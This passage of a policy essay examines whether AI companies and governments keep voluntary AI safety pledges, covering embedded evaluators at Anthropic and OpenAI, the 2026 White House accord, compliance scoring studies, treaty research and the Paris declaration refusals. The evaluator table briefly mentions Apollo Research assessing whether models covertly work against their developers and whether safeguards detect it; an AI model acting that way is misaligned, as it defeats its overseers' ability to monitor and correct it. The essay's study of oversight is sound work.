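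Anthropic announced its first arrangement 33 days after the essay. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could publicly challenge without revealing the hidden text.

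Anthropic withholds the design of its models from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. That is a reasonable precaution, and Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the section on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish.

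This promise has the unusual advantage that the people with access can report whether Anthropic is keeping it. If Anthropic locked METR out of its systems, METR could announce it. The disclosure argument also explains why the right to challenge redactions is valuable. Readers must know that a company has withheld something before they can ask why or draw any conclusion from its silence.

On November 5, METR published a separate assessment that it had begun before the September pledge. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of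 the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than it has over the embedded team.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. His argument is plausible, but a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment could make the same redactions. Readers have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports its conclusions.

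The main question is therefore how independent METR is. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

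One of METR's findings suggests that these ties have not silenced it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have had good reason to leave that out. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic's staff felt pressure to judge that models fell below the thresholds. METR can now publicly disagree with such a judgment, though it cannot overrule it.

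### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman had promised the same employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ in subject and in what the assessors may publish:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; free contact only with pre-approved employees |
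| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behavior after training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's. None of the four will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the evaluators' main purpose in Amodei's plan. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that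 no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the pilot. These rights don't help with anything an employee is afraid to mention. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact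 for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back.

OpenAI may still widen the program, since it calls this a first phase and Altman never set a date. But "employee-like access" was specific enough for critics to compare it with the terms as soon as OpenAI published them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company as saying that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord commits OpenAI to less than the pledge does, so the company can truthfully claim to be meeting the accord while falling short of the pledge.

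### The White House accord

President Trump signed the accord on September 29 with leaders of Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that the 308-word agreement lays out what advanced AI developers *should* do. Under that wording, a company that doesn't comply has disregarded advice, which is easier to excuse than breaking a promise.

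Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists the accord's four points. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, and give an internal team the power to make sure they work. It is also to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and the signatories specified no consequences for a company that ignored it.

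For two months the accord also had no dates. On December 3, officials met the companies and announced several, which CNA (2026) reported:

| Deadline | Step | How the White House described it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed to" |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | The companies "agreed to" |
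| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The signatories "committed to" |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance | The companies "will aim to" |

These dates are an improvement, because after December 31 a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. But the wording is the White House's, and its weakest verb, "aim," applies to the step that would review all the others. A company whose committee has not met by the end of January can still say that it aimed to. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so one could meet the January deadline with standards that require very little.

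The auditor's name would not prove much by itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfill the same commitment with audits of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or choose a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit if auditors needed formal qualifications, but her objection holds regardless. As in the example of the ten tests, the developer can choose the result, and here it also chooses the examiner.

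The accord does not provide for publishing audit findings either. The auditor and the internal team report to the board committee, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place without learning what it found. When the Associated Press asked how the government would monitor compliance, the White House did not answer directly. The journalist David Sanger (2026) thought the accord went beyond the 2023 White House pledges in one respect, because companies would embed outside experts with the power to blow the whistle. The accord's four points require less than that, since a company could satisfy them with an auditor who visits once and reports privately.

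The December deadline will probably reveal more about the other signatories than about Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already brought in evaluators. When the Associated Press asked the others about their plans in October, Google pointed to its existing testing and its work on industry norms, Meta pointed to its updated standards and board governance, and Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business did not respond. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because the deadline had not yet passed.

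### What states can check about each other

Governments have made promises about AI that nobody else can check. Sanger recalls that the Biden administration needed about 18 months to get China to agree to one sentence stating that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can see the other's launch procedures. The concrete result on AI from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 was a plan for experts from both countries to meet. Anyone can check whether they meet, but meeting does not restrict what either country builds.

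Physical equipment is easier to observe. If an AI chip with its cooling and networking draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a data center with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as roughly 120,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the buildings and cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies can examine power supplies, customs records and payments. These methods, which Wasil and colleagues discussed in a 2024 paper on verifying AI agreements, need little or no cooperation from the country being observed. A site with 1,000 chips uses only as much power as about 1,200 homes and would be much easier to hide.

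Two countries could therefore make a fairly credible promise today not to build data centers above a very large size. But they could not yet reliably verify what the chips inside a permitted data center were doing, because it looks much the same from outside whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. A satellite also could not confirm that a government had tested a model for dangerous capabilities before using it.

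In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways states could close this gap for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Since the approaches overlap, a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been rigorously tested.

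Secrecy is a harder problem between states than between a company and its evaluators. Detailed records of what a chip computes could prove that a country is obeying a limit, but they could also reveal how it trains its best models. A device that a rival helped design might also be used for spying, and a list of data centers could help a rival choose targets to attack. A monitor that reported only whether a rule had been broken would reveal less, but both countries would have to trust it.

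Arms control offers some precedents for this compromise. Brundage points to adversaries' inspections of nuclear weapon sites and to chemical factory inspections that protect trade secrets. He also cites an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect and measure each other's underground nuclear explosions. He proposes similar trials for AI, starting with companies. Software changes faster than warheads and factories, though, so an AI inspection could be out of date within days.

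Brundage also suggests an international system that pays whistleblowers for exposing false claims. Suppose 200 people know about a secret data center and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of exposure falls to about 18%. Such a system would therefore work best in countries where whistleblowers have less to fear, which are already the easiest to observe.

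Some governments may not want others to check. Brundage notes that a military might make its AI look more threatening to deter an attack. The disclosure argument assumes every sender wants to look as safe as possible. A state that wants its rivals to be afraid has a reason to stay silent even if its systems are harmless, so its silence is weaker evidence of danger than a company's.

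## What companies did after they pledged

Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic only in October 2026. Before then, outsiders had to judge whether AI companies had kept their promises mainly from what the companies published about themselves, though a few promises had deadlines that anyone could check.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with wording quoted from a promise, and scored all 16 companies on every indicator.

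A company earned a point for an indicator only if the researchers found documents, published by the company itself, showing that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks and press reports and used nothing published after 2024. Two of them independently scored every indicator and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13.3%. The averages for the eight promises also varied widely:

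| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Applying AI to major social problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

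Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for how well companies protect them, apparently because Palantir gets zero in one calculation and full marks in the other. Weight protection has the lowest average either way.

The top score of 92% is too generous because half of the companies make no audio or image models and received full marks for marking content they don't produce. Without those points, the overall average would fall from 53.3% to 50%. Two other items don't help distinguish careful companies, because every company earned points for them. All 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which counted as joining a forum on safety standards, and all had described what their models can do, which companies selling a model would do anyway.

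A company's score depends on how much it discloses as well as how it behaves. Suppose a company promises ten practices and follows them all. It scores 100% if it describes all ten, but 50% if it describes only five. A company that follows only five of the ten and describes all five also scores 50%.

Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish this kind of evidence, so a zero on another promise does not prove that a company broke it. On weight security, silence is weak evidence of a problem, because publishing details of the defenses would help attackers. This reason does not excuse the low score on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A company that offered rewards would almost certainly announce them, since a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that promise, and most of them probably had no such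 scheme for their AI models.

The method can also produce scores that are too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organizations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They wanted to credit any constructive step, because a promise as broad as "protecting children" gave them no standard for judging a company's overall conduct. They also had to assume that published descriptions were true.

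### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Officials updated the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before the deadline to add companies that had signed after the Seoul summit.

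By late 2025, 12 of 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Ten of the original 16 signatories were among the 12. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before pledging, so the promise to publish required nothing new of them. Of the other 13, seven produced a framework. Six of those seven, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, appeared within about ten days of the deadline. The Paris summit was a good occasion for publicity, but all six companies are unlikely to have chosen that moment without the pledge. This is the clearest evidence that a voluntary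 AI commitment changed what companies did, though it changed only whether and when they published a document.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded nine days after the deadline that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them, although Meta and xAI had each published something.

Signatories may have failed to publish frameworks for different reasons. Inflection lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit, and may have had no advanced model to write a framework for. Mistral kept releasing new models but still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had none either.

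It is harder to establish whether companies follow their published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) rated the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, based on the companies' survey answers. The Institute's reviewers looked at xAI again in mid-2026 and found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models. Unchecked survey answers are cheap talk, and xAI had an obvious reason to answer favorably.

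### Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's missed deadline

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. It published a six-page document about three weeks later and a fuller one in late April. In August, *Time* reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about how it assesses risks.

Google had described the first release as experimental, so by its account the report was not yet due. This argument has some basis, because developers do test early versions on users before settling on a final one. But Google had opened the model to the general public within days, and the risks a safety report covers do not depend on what the developer calls the release. Google could make this argument because the Seoul promise set no deadline for a report.

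xAI set itself a date and missed it. On the day of the Seoul deadline it published a short draft framework that applied only to future models, and it promised a revised version within three months. An earlier version of METR's list still labeled the framework a draft. The three months ended on May 10. In July xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report, and it published both the finished framework and the report on August 20, more than three months after its own deadline.

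xAI had set a clear date and indisputably missed it, whereas Google's critics had to argue about the meaning of "experimental". The date did not prevent the breach, which suggests that xAI expected little harm from missing it. Both companies eventually published, so a researcher who checked at the end of 2025 only whether the documents existed would have recorded both promises as kept. A compliance score therefore also needs to record when a company acted, because a safety report is most useful on the day a model comes out, when users and other developers have the least experience of it.

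### What the frameworks require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much each of the 12 published frameworks commits its company to do. The researchers, at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning.

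Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which developed their rules over decades, often after accidents, while AI companies have been writing frameworks only since 2023. A fairer comparison is with a framework that combines the strongest commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the combined framework would score 75% and the median was 20%.

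The researchers found that companies tended to use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pausing development. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. Outsiders often could not predict from a framework what the company would do, or tell afterward whether it had followed the framework.

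These scores measure written commitments, not conduct, so a company that wrote a strict framework and ignored it would score higher than a careful company that wrote a vague one. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that scoring involves judgment. Their results still help with interpreting METR's list, which counts Anthropic's framework and Cohere's as one entry each.

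### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside reviewers each graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic earned a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The other five got a D− or lower.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI weakened theirs by making exceptions for competition. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had retreated from its own. One reviewer saw similar exceptions throughout the industry.

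This finding is more reliable than the grades because it comes from comparing each company's present promises with its past ones, which anyone can do by reading the old and new versions. A count of published frameworks does not capture the change. All four companies still have a framework and would still appear on METR's list, but they have retreated from the most demanding part of the Seoul promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe.

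The same four companies had scored between 67% and 83% on the White House commitments, all well above the average. Their high scores on documented practices in 2024 did not predict that they would keep a promise that might make them fall behind competitors. The two records are consistent, because publishing a report on a model is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

The grades have several weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several reviewers share the concerns about AI risk that the Institute campaigns on. A panel of AI optimists would probably have given higher grades, though it would have found the same changes in the pledges. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalizes companies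 that publish their model weights, since their customers can add their own safeguards. This is a fair objection to some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the Institute had added a reviewer and two indicators since the previous edition.

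### Whether signing predicted anything

The index includes two companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which allows a rough comparison:

| Company | Signed in Seoul or later | Framework by June 2026 | Index score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
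| Z.ai | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | 0.33 |

The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but the difference comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks before the summit. The other four signatories average 0.80, only slightly more than the non-signatories, and even that gap may be partly artificial because the index gives companies credit for signing. The two non-signatories are also both Chinese and work under different laws.

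In the White House record, the seven companies that signed first had an average score of 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. But Inflection, which signed with the first group in July 2023, scored only 36.7%, below the second group's average. The other six, which were the highest scorers, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models. Their scores may therefore reflect their size and resources, or what they learned through the association, more than their readiness to sign.

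### What treaty research adds

Political scientists have debated a similar problem with treaties. In the early 1990s, some scholars noticed that states usually comply with their treaties even though other states rarely punish violations, and inferred that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that states may comply because their treaties require little. They called an agreement deep if it requires a state to act very differently from how it would have acted otherwise. A deep agreement gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

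How much a promise requires can matter more than how often companies keep it. Suppose developers would test each new model for six weeks without any promise. If they promise five weeks, all of them will comply, but the promise will add no testing. If they promise 12 weeks and only half of them comply, while the rest still test for six, the average rises to nine.

Many of the points in the White House scores came from shallow commitments. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which helps to sell them. The pause pledges were deep, at least on paper, and four leading companies withdrew or weakened them. Downs and colleagues would expect this of a deep promise without enforcement.

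Their opponents Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states often break treaties because the text is ambiguous or because they lack the means to comply, and that help and clarification then work better than punishment. Ambiguity probably explains some low scores on the White House commitments, and Inflection may have lacked the means to write a framework. Neither explanation fits xAI's missed deadline, since xAI chose the date and had the resources to build Grok 4 in the meantime.

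A second dispute concerned whether treaties change behavior or merely attract states that would have behaved well anyway. In a 2000 article, Beth Simmons found that countries were less likely to restrict payments for ordinary trade if they had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against doing so. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the Fund encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting the rule, so those that signed were different from the start. Using a statistical method meant to account for such differences, including ones that researchers cannot observe, she found that signing had little effect of its own.

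Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal that a treaty can both attract countries inclined to comply and then hold them to it. They criticized the assumptions behind von Stein's method and instead compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed. They found an effect of signing close to Simmons's original estimate. Even with decades of data on many countries, the answer can depend heavily on the statistical method.

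Whether pledges constrain companies or only screen them matters more to regulators than to customers. A regulator gains nothing by persuading companies to sign a pledge that doesn't constrain them. A customer trying to predict which companies will be careful can still use a pledge that only screens, provided that careless companies tend not to sign. The Seoul pledge is little help here, since companies as different as Anthropic and xAI both signed it.

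### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Pledges can also attract companies with bad records that want to improve their image. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a program that required members to adopt codes of safe practice. In the program's early years, the association did not use outside auditors or punish members that fell behind.

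*Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program reduced pollution. Federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined, and the reports began before the program did. King and Lenox could therefore compare each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry, and follow members and nonmembers from 1987 to 1996.

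They found no evidence that members improved faster than nonmembers. If anything, members improved more slowly, and companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong. A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) concluded that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. Members may have felt less pressure from regulators and neighbors once they could point to their membership.

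A study of members alone could have made the program look much more effective. Chemical plants in general were reducing their toxic emissions in those years, so members could have pointed to real reductions after joining. Only the comparison with nonmembers showed that those reductions were not unusual.

### What a comparison of AI companies would need

None of the studies of AI commitments has this design. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only at one point in time. Stelling and colleagues examined only companies that had published frameworks. The index covers both signers and non-signers, but its first edition appeared in late 2024, after the Seoul pledge.

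A better study would first need an outcome measured the same way for every company, preferably by someone other than the company. It would be easy to record how many days passed between a model's release and its safety report, and whether outsiders tested the model before release. Harm avoided would be a better outcome but is much harder to measure. Incident reports may eventually serve the same purpose as the emissions data, because California and the European Union require them whether or not a company has signed a voluntary pledge. However, these reports began after the White House and Seoul pledges, so they cannot show what companies did before then.

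The study would also need companies that resemble the signatories but did not sign. There are few of these, because nearly every leading American developer signed both pledges. Even with ideal data, the small number of developers would limit what researchers could conclude. For example, researchers might find that six of eight signatories tested their models properly, compared with three of eight similar non-signatories. If signing had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the signatories' favor about 16% of the time.

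Because there are few companies to compare, researchers could compare practices within each one. They could use archived documents to score each company on the 30 White House indicators in early 2023 and again in 2025, and do the same for safety practices that the pledge did not mention. If the promised practices improved much more than the others, the pledge probably had some effect. This would not be conclusive, because the White House may have asked for practices that companies already planned to adopt. Companies might also have moved staff from the other practices to the promised ones, which would make the pledge look more useful than it was.

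Researchers could record what AI companies do before the 2026 White House accord's first deadline, on December 31, and again a year later. Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models but did not sign the accord, so researchers could compare them with the signatories.

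## Refusing to sign: the United States, the United Kingdom and the Paris declaration

Nearly every leading American AI developer signed the White House and Seoul pledges, so there are few refusals to study among them. On February 11, 2025, however, two governments, the United States and the United Kingdom, declined to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Signing would have had almost no downside for them, so their refusals may be better evidence of what they wanted than the other governments' signatures are of what those governments wanted, though the two may have refused for opposite reasons.

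### What the signatories agreed to

The statement had no legal force. EU governments approved it on February 6 as an "NBI," or non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). The full text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities: wider access to AI, systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy," innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and more international cooperation.

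It would be hard to tell whether a signatory had broken the commitments in the Paris declaration. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of others to study its effect on jobs, but gave no dates or budgets. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. They said nothing about dangerous capabilities or about when a developer should stop.

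The Canadian list has 58 countries, including China, India, France and Japan, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. More than 100 countries sent participants, so over 40 did not sign. Most of the missing signatures reveal little, but those of the United States and the United Kingdom are more informative because both governments openly declined to sign after signing the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul.

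### The American and British explanations

Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He criticized two European laws, on online content and on data protection, and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also argued that established companies often ask for safety rules to protect their own position. However, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window."

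Vance did not explain the refusal itself, and the Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cited reports that American officials disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the UK did not sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The government also denied following the United States and pointed out that it had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

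Other officials were vaguer. The minister responsible for AI said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). According to PYMNTS, Reuters quoted a government source who mentioned specific language that the UK had been unable to amend.

Nobody in government publicly identified that language. In April 2025 Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that the minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the details. In July another minister, Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from a different peer by letter. The letter repeated the February explanation almost word for word and named no phrase. Naming one would have done the government little harm, so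 its failure to do so makes the official explanation somewhat less believable, although ministers may have wanted to avoid criticizing France's text in detail.

Initial reactions to Britain's refusal were divided. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said it risked undercutting the country's credibility on safe AI, while the trade body UKAI welcomed it as a sign of more pragmatic policy and closer work with American partners. Jeni Tennison of the nonprofit Connected by Data said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that it was unclear whether the government objected to anything in the text or was trying to please Trump and American investors.

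### The arithmetic of refusal

In the earlier example of a free pledge, 95% of reliable actors and 90% of unreliable ones signed, so a signature raised an observer's confidence that an actor was reliable from 50% to only about 51%. The other 5% of reliable actors and 10% of unreliable ones refused. A refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers the observer's confidence from 50% to about 33%.

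Of the 200 actors in that example, only 15 refuse, and five of those are reliable. The observer's confidence started at 50%, so it must still average 50% across all 200. The small rise for each of the many signers therefore has to balance a much larger fall for each of the few refusers. When nearly everyone signs a pledge, refusing is more informative than signing, if either is informative at all.

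A rare refusal is evidence about reliability only if the observer believes that reliable and unreliable actors refuse at different rates. If 5% of each group refused, an observer could not use a refusal to tell them apart. Which group is more likely to refuse depends on why actors refuse.

Some people wanted governments to refuse because the Paris text was too weak. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign and called the declaration extremely vague, according to CSIS. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is serious about AI safety, and that 10% of serious governments would reject a weak text, compared with 5% of the others. A refusal would then raise the observer's confidence that the government is serious to 67%. If 10% of each group refused, the serious governments because the text was too weak and the others because they disliked safety rules,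 the observer would learn nothing from a refusal about whether the government was serious.

A refusal to sign can lower confidence that a government cares about AI safety while raising confidence that it means what it signs. An administration that opposed the declaration could have signed it and ignored it without penalty. Refusing instead is mild evidence that it does not sign everything put in front of it, which makes its later signatures slightly more informative.

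### Four possible motives

The United States and the United Kingdom could have refused to sign for any of four reasons, or a combination of them. Each reason would lead observers to expect different conduct later.

| Motive | What the government should do later |
|---|---|
| It opposes AI regulation | Resist binding rules, at home and abroad |
| It found the text too weak on security | Spend money on AI security, legislate, and refuse still weaker texts |
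| It was following Washington (UK only) | Sign what the United States signs and refuse what the United States refuses |
| It disliked particular wording | Sign a similar text that leaves those words out |

### How much the American refusal added

President Trump had changed American AI policy before the summit. On January 20, 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. Vance mentioned the new order in Paris. A source close to the organizers said they had expected the United States to abstain, according to PYMNTS.

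Suppose an observer began January with 50% confidence that the administration would oppose AI safety rules. If an administration opposed to such rules were nine times as likely as any other to revoke the Biden order, the revocation would raise that confidence to 90%. If it were also twice as likely to refuse to sign in Paris, the refusal would raise confidence to about 95%, whereas without the revocation it would have raised it from 50% to 67%. Even if it were ten times as likely to refuse, confidence would rise only from 90% to 99%.

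The refusal did extend the administration's position beyond domestic policy, which was the subject of the January orders. An administration could dislike rules at home and still sign harmless international statements. Worldcrunch noted that the Paris text was the first international document drafted since Trump's return to office. By refusing it, the administration showed that it would not sign even a non-binding text from a summit hosted by an ally if it disliked the language.

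Much of the Trump administration's later conduct was consistent with this. In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026, despite American opposition, the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI that the Paris signatories had supported.

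Other conduct was harder to predict from the refusal. In June 2026 the same administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, a far harsher intervention than anything in the Paris text, and in September Trump promoted a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. Anyone who read the refusal as opposition to all government control of AI would not have expected the Anthropic order. Vance's speech was a better guide, because he also promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse by hostile governments. The administration seems to have opposed general safety regulation and international governance but been willing to control AI for national security.

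### What the UK did at home

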